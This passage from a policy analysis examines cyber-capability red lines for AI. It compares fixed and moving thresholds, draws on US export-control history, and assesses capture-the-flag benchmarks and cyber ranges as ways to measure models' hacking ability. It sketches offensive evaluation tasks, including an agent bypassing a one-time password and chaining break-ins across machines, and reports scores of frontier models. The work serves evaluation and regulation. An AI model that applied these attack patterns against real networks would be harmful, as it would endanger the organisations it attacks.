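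After Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor said the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Pausing, the most drastic safeguard, therefore depends on the size of a lead, much as uplift does. When several companies are close together, none has a significant lead, so under such a policy none would have to pause.

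These clauses bring a moving baseline into policies whose capability thresholds are fixed. The clearest case is Anthropic, which in 2025 measured some dangers against a 2023 baseline but could still lower its required safeguards if a rival behaved worse. A fixed trigger threshold guarantees that the company will look closely at a model, but not which safeguards it will then require.

A promise to be more protective than a rival also leaves room for much weaker safeguards. Suppose two companies block 99% and 95% of attack requests, and a third releases an equally dangerous model that blocks 60%. Either of the first two could drop to 65% and still keep the promise. OpenAI's condition about overall risk protects against such a drop, but it applies only to the risk each change adds, so a series of small relaxations could each pass it.

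Rival-release clauses have a reasonable purpose, because if only the careful companies stop, the less careful ones will end up with the most capable models. The Frontier Model Forum doubts that developers could keep to a static standard indefinitely without industry-wide or international rules. But a law binds every company in its territory, which removes much of the justification for these clauses. A legislature that copied one from company policy would give up the main advantage of legislating. Foreign competitors are a harder case, and probably the best argument for an international red line.

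### Ways to stop the drift

A fixed-year baseline prevents risk creep because each release is judged on all the growth since that year. But it doesn't account for changes unrelated to AI. If someone publishes a much better conventional hacking tool, a comparison with 2023 tools will count some of that tool's effect as uplift from the new model. Every leading model also soon exceeds the threshold, as the table showed and as happened with OpenAI's High threshold.

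Open-weight models make one part of this easier because, as AISI notes, providers can't change or withdraw them once they are in use. A regulator could save the best open model on the freeze date, and the software that runs it as an agent, then test it years later on the same targets as a new model. This would be far more reliable than reconstructing the internet of 2023.

A drafter can also combine a fixed ceiling with an uplift test. The rule's effect then depends heavily on whether it restricts models that fail either test or only those that fail both. In the next example, the public tools started at 1, the ceiling is 20, and the uplift threshold is twice the public tools' level.

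| New model | Public tools now | Uplift | Restricted if it fails either test | Restricted only if it fails both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1.3 | No | No |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | Yes | No |
| 30 | 20 | 1.5 | Yes | No |
| 60 | 20 | 3 | Yes | Yes |

Under the "either" rule, the uplift test catches sudden jumps and the ceiling catches slow growth. Of the ten releases at 1.4 times each, the first eight would pass and the ninth would exceed the ceiling. The "both" rule would allow all ten, because none of them doubles what is available. It avoids restricting models that add little, but it gives up the protection against slow growth that was the reason for having a ceiling.

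The "either" rule is better for a red line, provided that the two tests lead to different consequences. Failing the uplift test could require a closer assessment and a delay before any open-weight release, to give defenders time. Exceeding the ceiling could require proven safeguards, regardless of what rivals have done. A twofold uplift test would be too sensitive to justify a ban, because an error of a month or two in the estimated lag can change the result.

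The ceiling won't last forever either. At AISI's growth rate, public tools would reach a ceiling of 20 in about 20 months, and the best hosted models would get there four to seven months earlier. Unless the rule stops developers from publishing weights above the ceiling, it will restrict hosted models while attackers download equivalent ones. If a foreign developer publishes such a model anyway, the regulator has to decide which safeguards on hosted models still prevent any harm. It should decide this openly, because if the baseline adjusted automatically, the question would be settled without anyone noticing.

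That calls for scheduled review, which export-control regimes have long used for their technical limits. At current rates, capability would grow about 2.4-fold between reviews held every six months, nearly sixfold if they were a year apart and 34-fold if they were two years apart. A legislature that needs two years to amend a statute should leave the numbers to a regulator that can change them sooner. An unexpected jump in capability or a major open-weight release should trigger an early review.

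Reviewing a threshold can easily turn it into a moving baseline that rises in larger steps. If reviewers raise the limit each time because better models are available, capability grows by the same total amount, but over two or three large releases instead of the ten small ones. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could commit to standards at least as strict as those of the current ecosystem, and share enough information to make the comparison possible. This would stop any one company from having laxer standards than the rest, but all of them could still loosen their standards together.

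The rule should therefore specify what evidence justifies a higher limit. Evidence that organisations have repaired their systems would be a good reason, for instance if a saved model that once broke into most of a sample of typical networks now breaks into very few. The existence of a rival's model would not be enough. If the reviewers miss their deadline, the old limit should stay in force, because otherwise anyone who wanted a higher one could get it by delaying the meeting.

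## How export controls kept technical thresholds current

Governments had to choose between fixed and moving thresholds for export controls decades before anyone proposed a red line for AI. An export control usually sets a threshold for some measurable property of a technology and requires a licence to export anything above it. If the technology spreads, ordinary products eventually pass the threshold. Officials can then raise it, keep it and add exceptions, or tie it to what is already available. The United States raised the threshold for computers, added exceptions for encryption, and tied the AI threshold to public models.

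### Raising the limit on computer speed

Fast computers help design nuclear weapons and break codes, but they also have ordinary commercial uses. In the 1990s the United States rated them in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters needed a licence to send a computer above a set limit to countries such as China, India and Russia. The limit was a trigger threshold, meaning that crossing it led to scrutiny but usually not to refusal. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 applications for computers at or above the limit and approved 15.

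GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counts seven revisions since 1993, which together raised the limit nearly a thousandfold. (GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, is the audit agency of the US Congress.)

| Date | Limit in MTOPS | Destinations |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | About 200, judging by the thousandfold rise | Countries of concern |
| Before January 1996 | 1,500 | Most countries |
| From January 1996 | 2,000 | Most countries |
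| From August 2000 | 28,000 | Countries such as China and Russia |
| Until January 2002 | 85,000 | Countries such as China and Russia |
| From January 2002 | 190,000 | Countries such as China and Russia |

The early rows are only roughly comparable with the later ones, because limits varied by destination and, until 2000, by whether the buyer was military. *High Performance Computers* (2002), a chapter of an official report on export controls, shows that the separate limit for countries of less concern rose from 33,000 to 45,000 in the August 2000 round.

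The increases were also uneven. According to GAO, officials planning an increase in July 1999 hadn't changed the limits since January 1996. The limit for China and Russia then rose almost sevenfold between August 2000 and January 2002.

The seven revisions raised the threshold a thousandfold, by an average factor of about 2.7 each. At the growth rate AISI estimated for cyber tasks, a regulator would have to revise a cyber threshold nearly twice a year to keep it current in steps of that size.

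### Foreign availability and who had to prove it

The National Defense Authorization Act of 1998 required the President to justify each increase in the limit to Congress. The justification had to cover how far other countries could supply computers between the old and new limits, what military uses those computers might have, and how those uses would affect national security.

The first of these resembles an older test in export law called *foreign availability*. The government assesses whether suppliers outside the United States offer items of comparable quality in large enough quantities to make the US control ineffective. If they do, American sellers lose business while buyers can still get the item elsewhere, and the government has a reason to lift the control.

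The President's report of December 2001 relied on a forecast that ten manufacturers would soon be selling servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. Such a server would run at close to 190,000 MTOPS, so the new limit was in effect the expected speed of a commercial product. Defense Department officials told GAO that the administration had based the number on the market and on what it thought it could control, not on military uses.

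GAO checked with the ten companies and found that by May 2002 only Unisys, an American company, was making such a server. None of the five foreign companies on the list had one, although the law specifically required an assessment of supply from other countries.

Commerce had not formally assessed foreign availability, which the law did not require for this decision. Officials said that industry had made its case informally, and senior officials later told GAO that the department lacked the resources for a formal assessment. So the President was legally required to justify the change, but the evidence came from companies that wanted it. A coalition of computer makers had requested a higher limit in August 2001. However, Commerce rejected a similar claim from makers of semiconductor equipment, even though they had evidence that foreign competitors were selling to controlled destinations.

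The State and Commerce Departments argued more convincingly that buyers could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster. GAO had concluded in 2000 that controls on individual machines were ineffective for this reason. But an October 2001 Defense Department study found that clusters did not match the overall performance of single high-performance machines, and GAO noted that clusters were harder to run. Open-weight models raise the same question of how well an uncontrolled substitute performs.

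The President's report said little about danger. In 2001 the Energy Department had found that computers of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers. The limit was already 8.5 times that level before the President raised it to 19 times that level. The State Department replied that designers could do such work slightly more slowly on uncontrolled computers. If so, raising the limit added little danger, but only because the old limit no longer prevented such work.

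Congress had separately ordered annual assessments of the cumulative effect of licensed exports of sensitive technology. These assessments could have revealed risk creep, but the Defense Department had not completed them. Even complete assessments would have missed part of the problem, because computers below the new limit no longer needed a licence and so would not have been counted.

The increase went ahead despite these gaps, as earlier increases had. The 1998 law required a justification but evidently gave nobody an effective way to block a poorly justified increase.

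### Agreeing on the number and replacing the measure

The United States also raised its limit without the agreement of its partners in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum of 33 countries that coordinates controls on goods with both military and civilian uses. The partners' control level stayed at 28,000 MTOPS, so American companies could sell faster computers without a licence than their foreign competitors could. State Department officials worried that later agreements would be harder to reach.

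The forum revised its list in December 2002. A year later, the United States raised its formal control level from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS to implement the revision, according to *High Performance Computer Update* (2003). Until then, it had allowed exports of computers between the two levels under a licence exception. An international cyber red line could face the same problem if each government could create exceptions to the agreed number.

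By 2002 officials and companies also thought MTOPS was a poor measure of what modern computers could do. Commerce told GAO that it couldn't simply drop the measure, because Congress had written it into the 1998 law. The State Department warned that one alternative, based on an adjusted count of calculations per second, had the same problems and would favour some manufacturers over others.

In 2006 regulators nevertheless replaced MTOPS with Adjusted Peak Performance, which also uses an adjusted count of calculations per second. The new measure was still in the regulations in January 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, amended them with its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). A cyber law that named a particular benchmark could become outdated as the 1998 law did, and probably sooner, since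 models can saturate a benchmark within months.

### Keeping the key length and adding exceptions

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The length of the key, measured in bits, is a rough guide to strength because each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper might have to try. US export controls on encryption in the 1990s depended on key length. Products with longer keys became widely available abroad, which undermined the controls, and the government relaxed them.

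The regulations that BIS amended in January 2025 still include key-length limits. They cover encryption with a key longer than 56 bits if the same key encrypts and decrypts the data. For RSA, a common method that uses separate keys, the limit is 512 bits. Everyday software exceeds the 56-bit limit because it commonly uses 128-bit keys, which have about 4.7 × 10^21 times as many possible values as 56-bit keys.

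Exceptions make such a low limit workable. The main one releases mass-market products from the national-security and encryption controls, though not from some anti-terrorism controls, once they have the right classification. Sellers can sometimes assign that classification themselves. Other exceptions cover bank equipment, many smart cards and short-range cordless phones. The regulations also explain why an exercise bike with a built-in web browser isn't controlled as an encryption product.

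A regulator could keep a fixed cyber threshold in use by exempting products already on general sale, as export controls did with mass-market encryption. The exemption would be riskier for AI models than it was for encryption, which mainly protects its users and so did the public little direct harm as it spread. An AI model that can break into hospital networks becomes more dangerous when everyone can buy it, and the exemption would lift controls on exactly those models.

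### The AI Diffusion rule's moving baseline

The BIS framework of January 2025, usually called the AI Diffusion rule, controlled the weights of AI models, the numerical values a model learns in training. It applied to closed models, those with unpublished weights, if their training took at least 10^26 mathematical operations. Exporting the weights would have required a licence, with exceptions for some buyers. BIS would have refused licences by default, except for 18 listed destinations such as Britain and Japan.

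BIS based even the fixed threshold partly on availability. It reasoned that models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations were already stored around the world and available from foreign sources, so controlling them would not work. It expected the next generation, above that level, to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

BIS did not control open-weight models because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, reasoning that nobody would have a motive to steal weights when better ones were freely available.

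To apply the exemption, officials would find the most capable published model, using "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". They would then estimate how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. A closed model trained with fewer operations than that would be exempt. Officials could not lower the estimate when methods improved, so the exemption could grow but not shrink. At first the exemption would have had no effect, because BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

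This is a moving baseline, but unlike the uplift thresholds, it has no tenfold or twofold margin. Any lead over the best open model, however small, would have kept a closed model under control. If operations tracked capability closely and open models stayed about four months behind, as Epoch AI estimated for general ability in 2026, the exemption would have released a new leading model from control after about four months.

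The number of operations is only a rough measure of capability, as BIS acknowledged when it noted that closed developers had private methods that got more out of the same computing. In a hypothetical example, matching the best open model would take 2 × 10^26 operations with published methods.

| Closed model | Training operations | Compared with the best open model | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|---|
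| Ordinary methods, small budget | 1.5 × 10^26 | Weaker | No |
| Better private methods, small budget | 1.5 × 10^26 | Stronger | No |
| Inefficient methods, large budget | 3 × 10^26 | Weaker | Yes |
| Ordinary methods, large budget | 3 × 10^26 | Stronger | Yes |

The two middle results contradict the reason for the exemption. A stronger model is exempt because its developer trained it cleverly, while a model that nobody has reason to steal remains controlled. BIS could have avoided this by comparing the two models' abilities directly, but exporters would then have been less certain whether the controls applied to them.

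The exemption had stricter rules about who had to supply the proof than the 2001 computer decision did. An exporter could classify its own model as exempt only by relying on guidance from BIS or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department. Otherwise it had to ask BIS for a ruling.

None of this was tested in practice. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days earlier Commerce announced that it planned to rescind the rule and would not enforce it. A year later, the law firm Pillsbury (2026) was still advising clients that the rule was legally in effect. GAO had just concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the press release announcing non-enforcement was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

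BIS rescinded the framework on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that this removed the control on model weights. The replacement sets a fixed limit for hardware. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that gives companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. As chips get faster, it will take fewer of them to reach the limit, so BIS may have to keep raising it, as officials did with MTOPS.

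### What carries over to cyber capability

All these rules had an advantage over a cyber threshold because most of their numbers could be read off a specification or a training record. Key length is a whole number that the designer chooses. For a simple neural network, BIS counted training operations as six times the number of learned values times the number of training examples. A network with a trillion learned values would reach 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion examples. Even this count needed extra rules, for instance on when to include the computing used to generate training data with another AI model.

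Cyber ability has no such formula. The AI Diffusion rule had the same problem where it referred to capability, because BIS did not name the benchmarks in its aggregate or say how to weight them. An aggregate would also have been a poor guide to hacking ability, because a closed model could be average overall but exceptionally good at finding vulnerabilities.

The AI Diffusion rule restricted where copies of a model's weights could go, but it placed no new limits on foreign customers who used a model over the internet. An attacker with an account on a hosted service doesn't need the weights, so a cyber red line would also have to cover that kind of access, along with attackers in the developer's own country.

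A foreign-availability test should be easier to apply to open-weight models than it was to computers. Quantity is hardly an issue, since anyone can copy the model. In 2001 Commerce relied on manufacturers' websites and promises about servers that mostly didn't exist yet, but a regulator can test an open-weight model on the day it comes out. The regulator could therefore require a developer that wants a higher limit to point to an existing model that matches its own in the same tests, and not accept forecasts of what rivals will soon release.

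## Capture-the-flag exercises as the measure

A regulator has to test a model's cyber ability because nobody can determine it from a specification. The cheapest tests are capture-the-flag exercises (CTFs), which developers already use to help decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. One laboratory has proposed using a CTF score as a warning line.

### How an evaluation runs

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) is a public test made up of 40 tasks from professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024. The tasks cover cryptography, web security, reverse engineering, forensics, exploitation and miscellaneous problems. The fastest human team took 2 minutes on the easiest task and almost 25 hours on the hardest.

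Each task comes with a short description and some files. One task targets a website that requires a one-time password. The agent gets a copy of the site's code with a fake flag in it, while the real flag is on a running copy of the site. To get the real flag, the agent has to spot a username and password in the code, find a bug that lets it skip the one-time password, and use the two together.

The agent works on an isolated machine running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools, and reaches the target over a private network. At each step, the model reads the task and its last few results, then writes a command. The test software runs the command and returns the output. Zhang and colleagues allowed 15 steps and one attempt per task, and limited most models' replies to 2,000 tokens.

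A program then compares the agent's answer with the flag and marks the task 1 or 0. The score is the share of tasks solved, so each Cybench task is worth 2.5 percentage points. No human has to judge the attempt, which is a large advantage if the result might end up in court. But an agent that gets stuck at the last step scores the same as one that never started, so Zhang and colleagues also split each task into smaller questions. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 10% of the tasks without guidance, but answered 47% of these questions.

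### How many tries

Testers use "attempt" to mean either a guess at the flag within one run or a complete new run. Extra guesses seem to matter little. In Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), models could submit three flags per run, and 83 of the 90 successes came on the first submission.

Extra runs can greatly raise the chance of at least one success, as in the earlier example of an exploit that works in 5% of attempts. A model that solves a task 20% of the time has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent runs (1 − 0.8^10). The next table applies the same formula to an invented 40-task test, in which the model's chance of solving each task in a single run is 50% for ten tasks, 20% for ten, 5% for ten and zero for the rest.

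| | 1 run | 5 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task with a 5% chance per run | 5% | 23% | 40% | 79% |
| Task with a 20% chance per run | 20% | 67% | 89% | Over 99% |
| Task with a 50% chance per run | 50% | 97% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Score on the whole test | 19% | 47% | 57% | 70% |

The same model scores from 19% to 70%. This range assumes that runs are independent, but real runs are less so, because a model that misunderstands a task may misunderstand it every time. When Zhang and colleagues allowed three runs instead of one, GPT-4o rose from 12.5% to 17.5%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at 17.5%.

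*Pass@1* is the success rate in a single run, and *pass@30* is the share of tasks solved at least once in 30 runs. The two are easy to confuse. AI World's *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 100% at pass@30. A web summary of Anthropic's results, also titled *Cybench*, lists the figure as pass@1 averaged over 30 runs. If the summary is right, the model succeeded in nearly every run, which is a much stronger result than solving each task at least once.

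Whether pass@1 or pass@30 is the better measure depends on the attack. Someone writing an exploit against their own copy of a program can fail 29 times without anyone noticing, so pass@30 is better. For an intrusion into a monitored network, pass@1 is probably better.

### Scores since 2024

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models in 2024, and none could solve, without guidance, any task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. The table shows how much scores have changed since then, and includes figures from TakeoverBench, a website that tracks dangerous capabilities.

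| Model | Released | Cybench score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 17.5% | Zhang and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 25% | Shanghai AI Lab |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 38% | TakeoverBench |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 55% | TakeoverBench |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 89% | Summary of Anthropic's results |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 100% | Summary of Anthropic's results |
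| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 100% | Summary of Anthropic's results |

The testers used different set-ups, so small differences between rows mean little. Anthropic also ran only 35 of the 40 tasks because of infrastructure limits, so a perfect score on those guarantees only 87.5% on the full set. Even so, Cybench is saturated and can no longer be used to rank the best models by hacking ability.

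On OpenAI's set of professional-level challenges, scores rose from 27% for GPT-5 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025. OpenAI reported another jump with GPT-5.2-Codex but still placed that model below its High threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High, scored 77.6%, according to LLM Stats' *Cybersecurity CTFs*.

If that figure comes from the same set, less than two points separate a model below High from one that OpenAI treated as High, so the CTF score alone can't have made the difference. According to OwnYourAI, a vendor that summarised the system card, OpenAI used three tests: the CTF set, CVE-Bench (which uses real web vulnerabilities), and a cyber range. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

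Harder sets still separated the leading models in spring 2026. On AISI's expert-level CTF tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%, according to gentic news in *GPT-5.5 Ties Claude Mythos in Enterprise Cyber Attack Tests, AISI Finds*. These figures predate GPT-6 Astra, which has since scored at or near the maximum on other tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that it solved 20 of the 22 challenges in the company's "Atomic" suite at least once. According to the security vendor Penligent, Astra scored 100% on the public version of ExploitBench, where GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 78.5%.

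### A proposed cut-off

Shanghai AI Lab's 2025 report is unusual because it set numerical thresholds on benchmark scores. It sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards before release, and one in the red zone should not be developed or deployed further until its developer reduces the risk.

The lab calculates a safety score for cyber risk by subtracting the model's benchmark score from 1. It recommends an early warning when the score falls below 0.6 on Cybench, which means the model solves more than 40% of the tasks. This threshold applies to "uplift" risk, where AI helps a human attacker. For autonomous attacks, the threshold is 0.5 on PACEbench, a harder test that the lab built from known vulnerabilities in real software.

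The name "safety score" is misleading because the score measures only failure at hacking. A model that can't hack scores well, and so does a capable one that refuses the tasks. The "uplift" label is also odd, because the Cybench test has no human participants and no baseline, so the line is an absolute threshold.

The lab bases both lines on its test results, but it doesn't explain why it set the Cybench threshold at 40% rather than 20% or 80%. The cut-offs are round numbers slightly above the results of the best models of July 2025. The most capable model on Cybench had a safety score of 0.75, and the most capable on PACEbench had 0.58. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed 12 developers' policies and found that none justified in advance where it set its thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum still lists how test performance translates into risk as an open question.

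The lab calls the cut-offs a preliminary reference and uses them only as trigger thresholds. It declined to base a red line on them because it considers current benchmarks neither comprehensive nor realistic enough. For a red line, it wants realistic simulations of critical infrastructure, with cybersecurity experts making the final judgement.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 crossed the Cybench line less than three months after the lab finished testing on 10 July 2025. It came out on 29 September with a score of 55%, or a safety score of 0.45. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview have safety scores of zero. Grok-4.1 Thinking, a weaker model, is still on the safe side of the line, with a score of 39% on LLM Stats' *CyBench* and a safety score of 0.61.

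A regulator can conclude very little from a result that close to the line. If the 40 tasks are a random sample of professional-level puzzles, a model that solves 16 of them could have a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 55%. The safety score also depends on the number of runs. The lab gave each model one run per Cybench task, which would give the invented model in the earlier table a score of 0.81. With five runs per task, its score would drop to 0.53 and cross the line.

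The PACEbench line has a different problem, because the test has changed. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an update of the lab's report, more than doubled the number of tasks and changed the weights.

| Part of PACEbench | 2025 version | 2026 version | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| One known flaw on one machine | 9 tasks, 30% of score | 17 tasks, 20% | 59% |
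| Several machines at once | 3 tasks, 20% | 7 tasks, 30% | 37% |
| Attack chained across machines | 1 task, 20% | 5 tasks, 30% | 13% |
| Target behind a web firewall | 2 tasks, 30% | 3 tasks, 20% | 33% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest score in 2025, at 41.7%. That score is consistent with success on six of the nine single flaws, one of the three multi-machine tasks and the weaker of the two firewalls. With the same success rates in each part, the 2026 weights would lower its score to 33.3%, further from the red line, even though the model would be no less capable.

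In both versions, a model could solve every task in the first two rows, fail everything else and get a safety score of exactly 0.5. It would not trigger the warning, which applies only below 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest on the 2026 version, at 0.335, which gives it a safety score of 0.665. The 0.335 is uncertain because Liu and colleagues list three models in their table as beating one firewall but write in the text that none did. Without that success, Sonnet 4.5 would score about 0.27.

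The update covers models available by January 2026. Later models have completed long attacks on simulated networks, so today's best models would probably cross the PACEbench line too, but that is an inference from other tests.

### What the puzzles leave out

A capture-the-flag (CTF) task names a server, and the agent knows that the server has a flaw because there would otherwise be no puzzle. Liu and colleagues call this a "presumption of guilt". A real attacker faces hundreds of machines, most of them without any useful flaw, and can waste days on the wrong ones. PACEbench tests whether agents can find the right target by mixing vulnerable machines with secure ones. Gemini 3 Pro solved 47% of the tasks with a single flawed machine but only 16% of those with several machines. Some of the several-machine tasks also require more than one break-in, so having to find the target may not explain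 the whole drop.

In most CTFs, nobody monitors the agent, so it can try ten thousand passwords or crash the server without penalty. On a company's network, a security team might notice and cut it off. PACEbench's firewalls make attacks harder by blocking suspicious requests, but they don't prompt a human to investigate.

Most puzzles also test one skill at a time, so they provide little evidence of whether a model can use one break-in to reach the next machine. In the lab's 2025 tests, several models took over the first machine in a chain but failed to move on because they lost track of the overall goal or didn't use what they had just found. Models have since improved greatly at this in cyber ranges, but Cybench scores would not have shown the improvement.

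Finally, every capture-the-flag task has a solution. Zhang and colleagues wrote a solution script for each Cybench task to confirm that it could be solved. People who search for zero-days don't know whether there is one to find. Irregular's FrontierCyber test is closer to that kind of search because it uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra found and exploited several zero-days in that test, but it left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none in the top tier.

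These omissions mostly make CTF scores overstate what a model could do to a well-defended organisation, but the scores can understate what it could do to a badly defended one. An attacker can log in to an office network with a default password without the several separate insights into cryptography that some of Cybench's hardest tasks require. Shanghai AI Lab also notes that it didn't test advanced social engineering or writing malware, both of which could help an attacker who is bad at CTF tasks.

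### Leaked solutions and different set-ups

CTFs are also open to contamination, because competitors often publish their solutions, which can end up in a model's training data. Zhang and colleagues describe a case from another CTF collection in which a version of Claude 3 beat the median human score on a competition's 2022 finals but got no points on the 2023 finals, which took place after the model's training data ended.

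In the original Cybench tests, nearly all the successes were on tasks newer than the model's training data, although the researchers couldn't be sure about Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the tasks, solution scripts and write-ups have been public since 2024, so any recent model may have been trained on them. Shanghai AI Lab's agents also had unrestricted internet access and could in principle have looked up the answers.

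Leaked solutions probably explain only part of the rise in scores. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered GPT-5 in elite competitions, and in one of that year's hardest it finished 25th, ahead of 93% of the human participants. The puzzles were new, so it could hardly have memorised their solutions. But nobody can say how much of a 100% score on Cybench comes from skill and how much from memory. The earlier suggestion to use private test systems that engineers replace over time applies here too.

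Scores also depend on elicitation, the tools and settings that testers use to bring out a model's ability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 22.5% of Cybench tasks in Shanghai AI Lab's tests but 17.5% on Princeton HAL's *Cybench Leaderboard*, a difference of two tasks. For Claude Sonnet 4, the lab reports 22.5% and TakeoverBench reports 35%. The lab turned off the model's extended reasoning, which may explain much of this gap. In the lab's tests of Qwen-3-32b, turning reasoning on raised the score from 5% to 17.5%.

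Giving a model more tools doesn't always improve its score. When Zhang and colleagues gave two models a more flexible command line, with three runs per task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 17.5% to 20%, while GPT-4o fell from 17.5% to 10%. A law that required the same tools in every test would make results comparable but would understate the ability of any model that worked better with different ones. Testers could instead try several set-ups and count the best result, since an attacker would do the same.

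### Whether a low score clears a model

CTFs are a practical measure because they are cheap, anyone can repeat them, and scoring is automatic. On Princeton HAL's leaderboard, one run through all 40 Cybench tasks cost $5.88 with OpenAI's o3-mini and $266 with GPT-4.5. Thirty runs would cost about $180 and $8,000 respectively, far less than any trial with human volunteers.

Defenders of CTFs can also accept that a high score proves little about real attacks and still use a low score to rule out danger. If a model can't solve a self-contained puzzle with a known answer, it seems unlikely to break into a real network, which is usually harder.

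GPT-5's results are a serious problem for this argument. In August 2025 it scored 27% on OpenAI's set of puzzles, and by November Reworr and colleagues had shown that it finished just behind the world's third-ranked team. The two tests used different puzzles, and OpenAI's may have been harder. But a regulator who had treated 27% as proof of weakness would have cleared a model that could compete with some of the best human hackers.

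Many failures also come from the limits of the test. Shanghai AI Lab stopped a run after 30 messages or three wrong flags. Three wrong flags are some evidence about a model's ability, but a model that runs out of messages might have succeeded with more, and an attacker could easily raise the limit.

A test of 40 tasks is too small to give strong reassurance. Llama 3.1 8B solved none of them, but if they are a fair sample, its true success rate on similar puzzles could still be as high as 7% at the usual 95% confidence level. Nobody worries about this model, because it is weak at everything else too, but a 7% success rate would be a lot for an attacker who can make a thousand attempts.

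A low score is therefore good evidence of low capability only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. Besides using strong tools and a model that rarely refuses, as OpenAI does, they would need to run each task dozens of times with a generous token budget and include easy tasks that resemble attacks on neglected systems. If a model still fails nearly every task, testers can probably skip the more expensive tests. No leading model would qualify for this exemption today, but it could save a regulator much work on the many smaller models released every year.

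## Cyber ranges as the measure

A cyber range tests much of what a capture-the-flag exercise leaves out, because the model has to move through a network and use each break-in to reach the next machine. It is the closest test available for a threshold that refers to complete attacks, as part of OpenAI's Critical definition does. AISI has published results on three ranges, and models have now solved all of them.

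### How testers build and score a range

Engineers build a range from virtual machines that stand in for an organisation's computers, servers and databases. They choose which defences to switch on and give the model a goal, such as reaching a protected file. UK AISI says experts placed chains of vulnerabilities in its earlier ranges, so that exploiting one opens the way to the next. The model starts with access to the network, so these ranges don't test whether it could break in from outside.

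*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes The Last Ones, a cyber range in which the model must steal data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. The steps include reconnaissance, stealing passwords, moving between machines and reverse engineering. The model works from a Kali Linux machine and can use up to 100 million tokens per run. That is far more text than it can read at once, so the software condenses the record of earlier work during the run.

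AISI reports both the average number of steps completed and the number of runs that reach the end, and the two can give different impressions of a model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten runs. Most of the gap between the two models came from those three runs, since the other seven must have averaged about 18 steps ((220 − 96) / 7), only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

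Counting the steps a model completes gives earlier warning than counting only finished attacks. A model that improves from 10 steps to 25 is clearly becoming more dangerous, but it scores zero both times if only finished attacks count. For a ban, finishing the attack is probably the better measure, because an attacker who gets through 31 of the 32 steps may come away without the data. The steps also differ in difficulty, so completing 22 isn't twice as good as completing 11.

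Scoring by steps works only if the builders have planted a known route. Without one, they could still give credit for intermediate goals, such as taking over one part of the network, but a model might reach the final goal without achieving any of them.

### The first two ranges

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI then tested a later version, which finished it in six of ten runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in three of ten. The later Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, in three of ten runs. Help Net Security describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer system that runs equipment in factories and power plants.

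Models solved the 32-step range before the seven-step one, so the number of steps is a poor guide to a range's difficulty. A range's name can also be misleading. When the April version failed on Cooling Tower, AISI warned that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range. A regulator therefore couldn't have used the score to judge the model's danger to power plants.

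The two versions of Mythos Preview also show that a test result applies only to the version tested. A regulator who tested only the April version would have recorded that the model couldn't finish Cooling Tower. AISI points out that its estimates of the best models' abilities can change with later versions of the same model.

### What ten runs can establish

Suppose a law restricted any model that finishes the cyber range The Last Ones more than half the time. Ten runs would be too few to tell whether a model exceeds that limit, even if it finished only three of them or as many as six.

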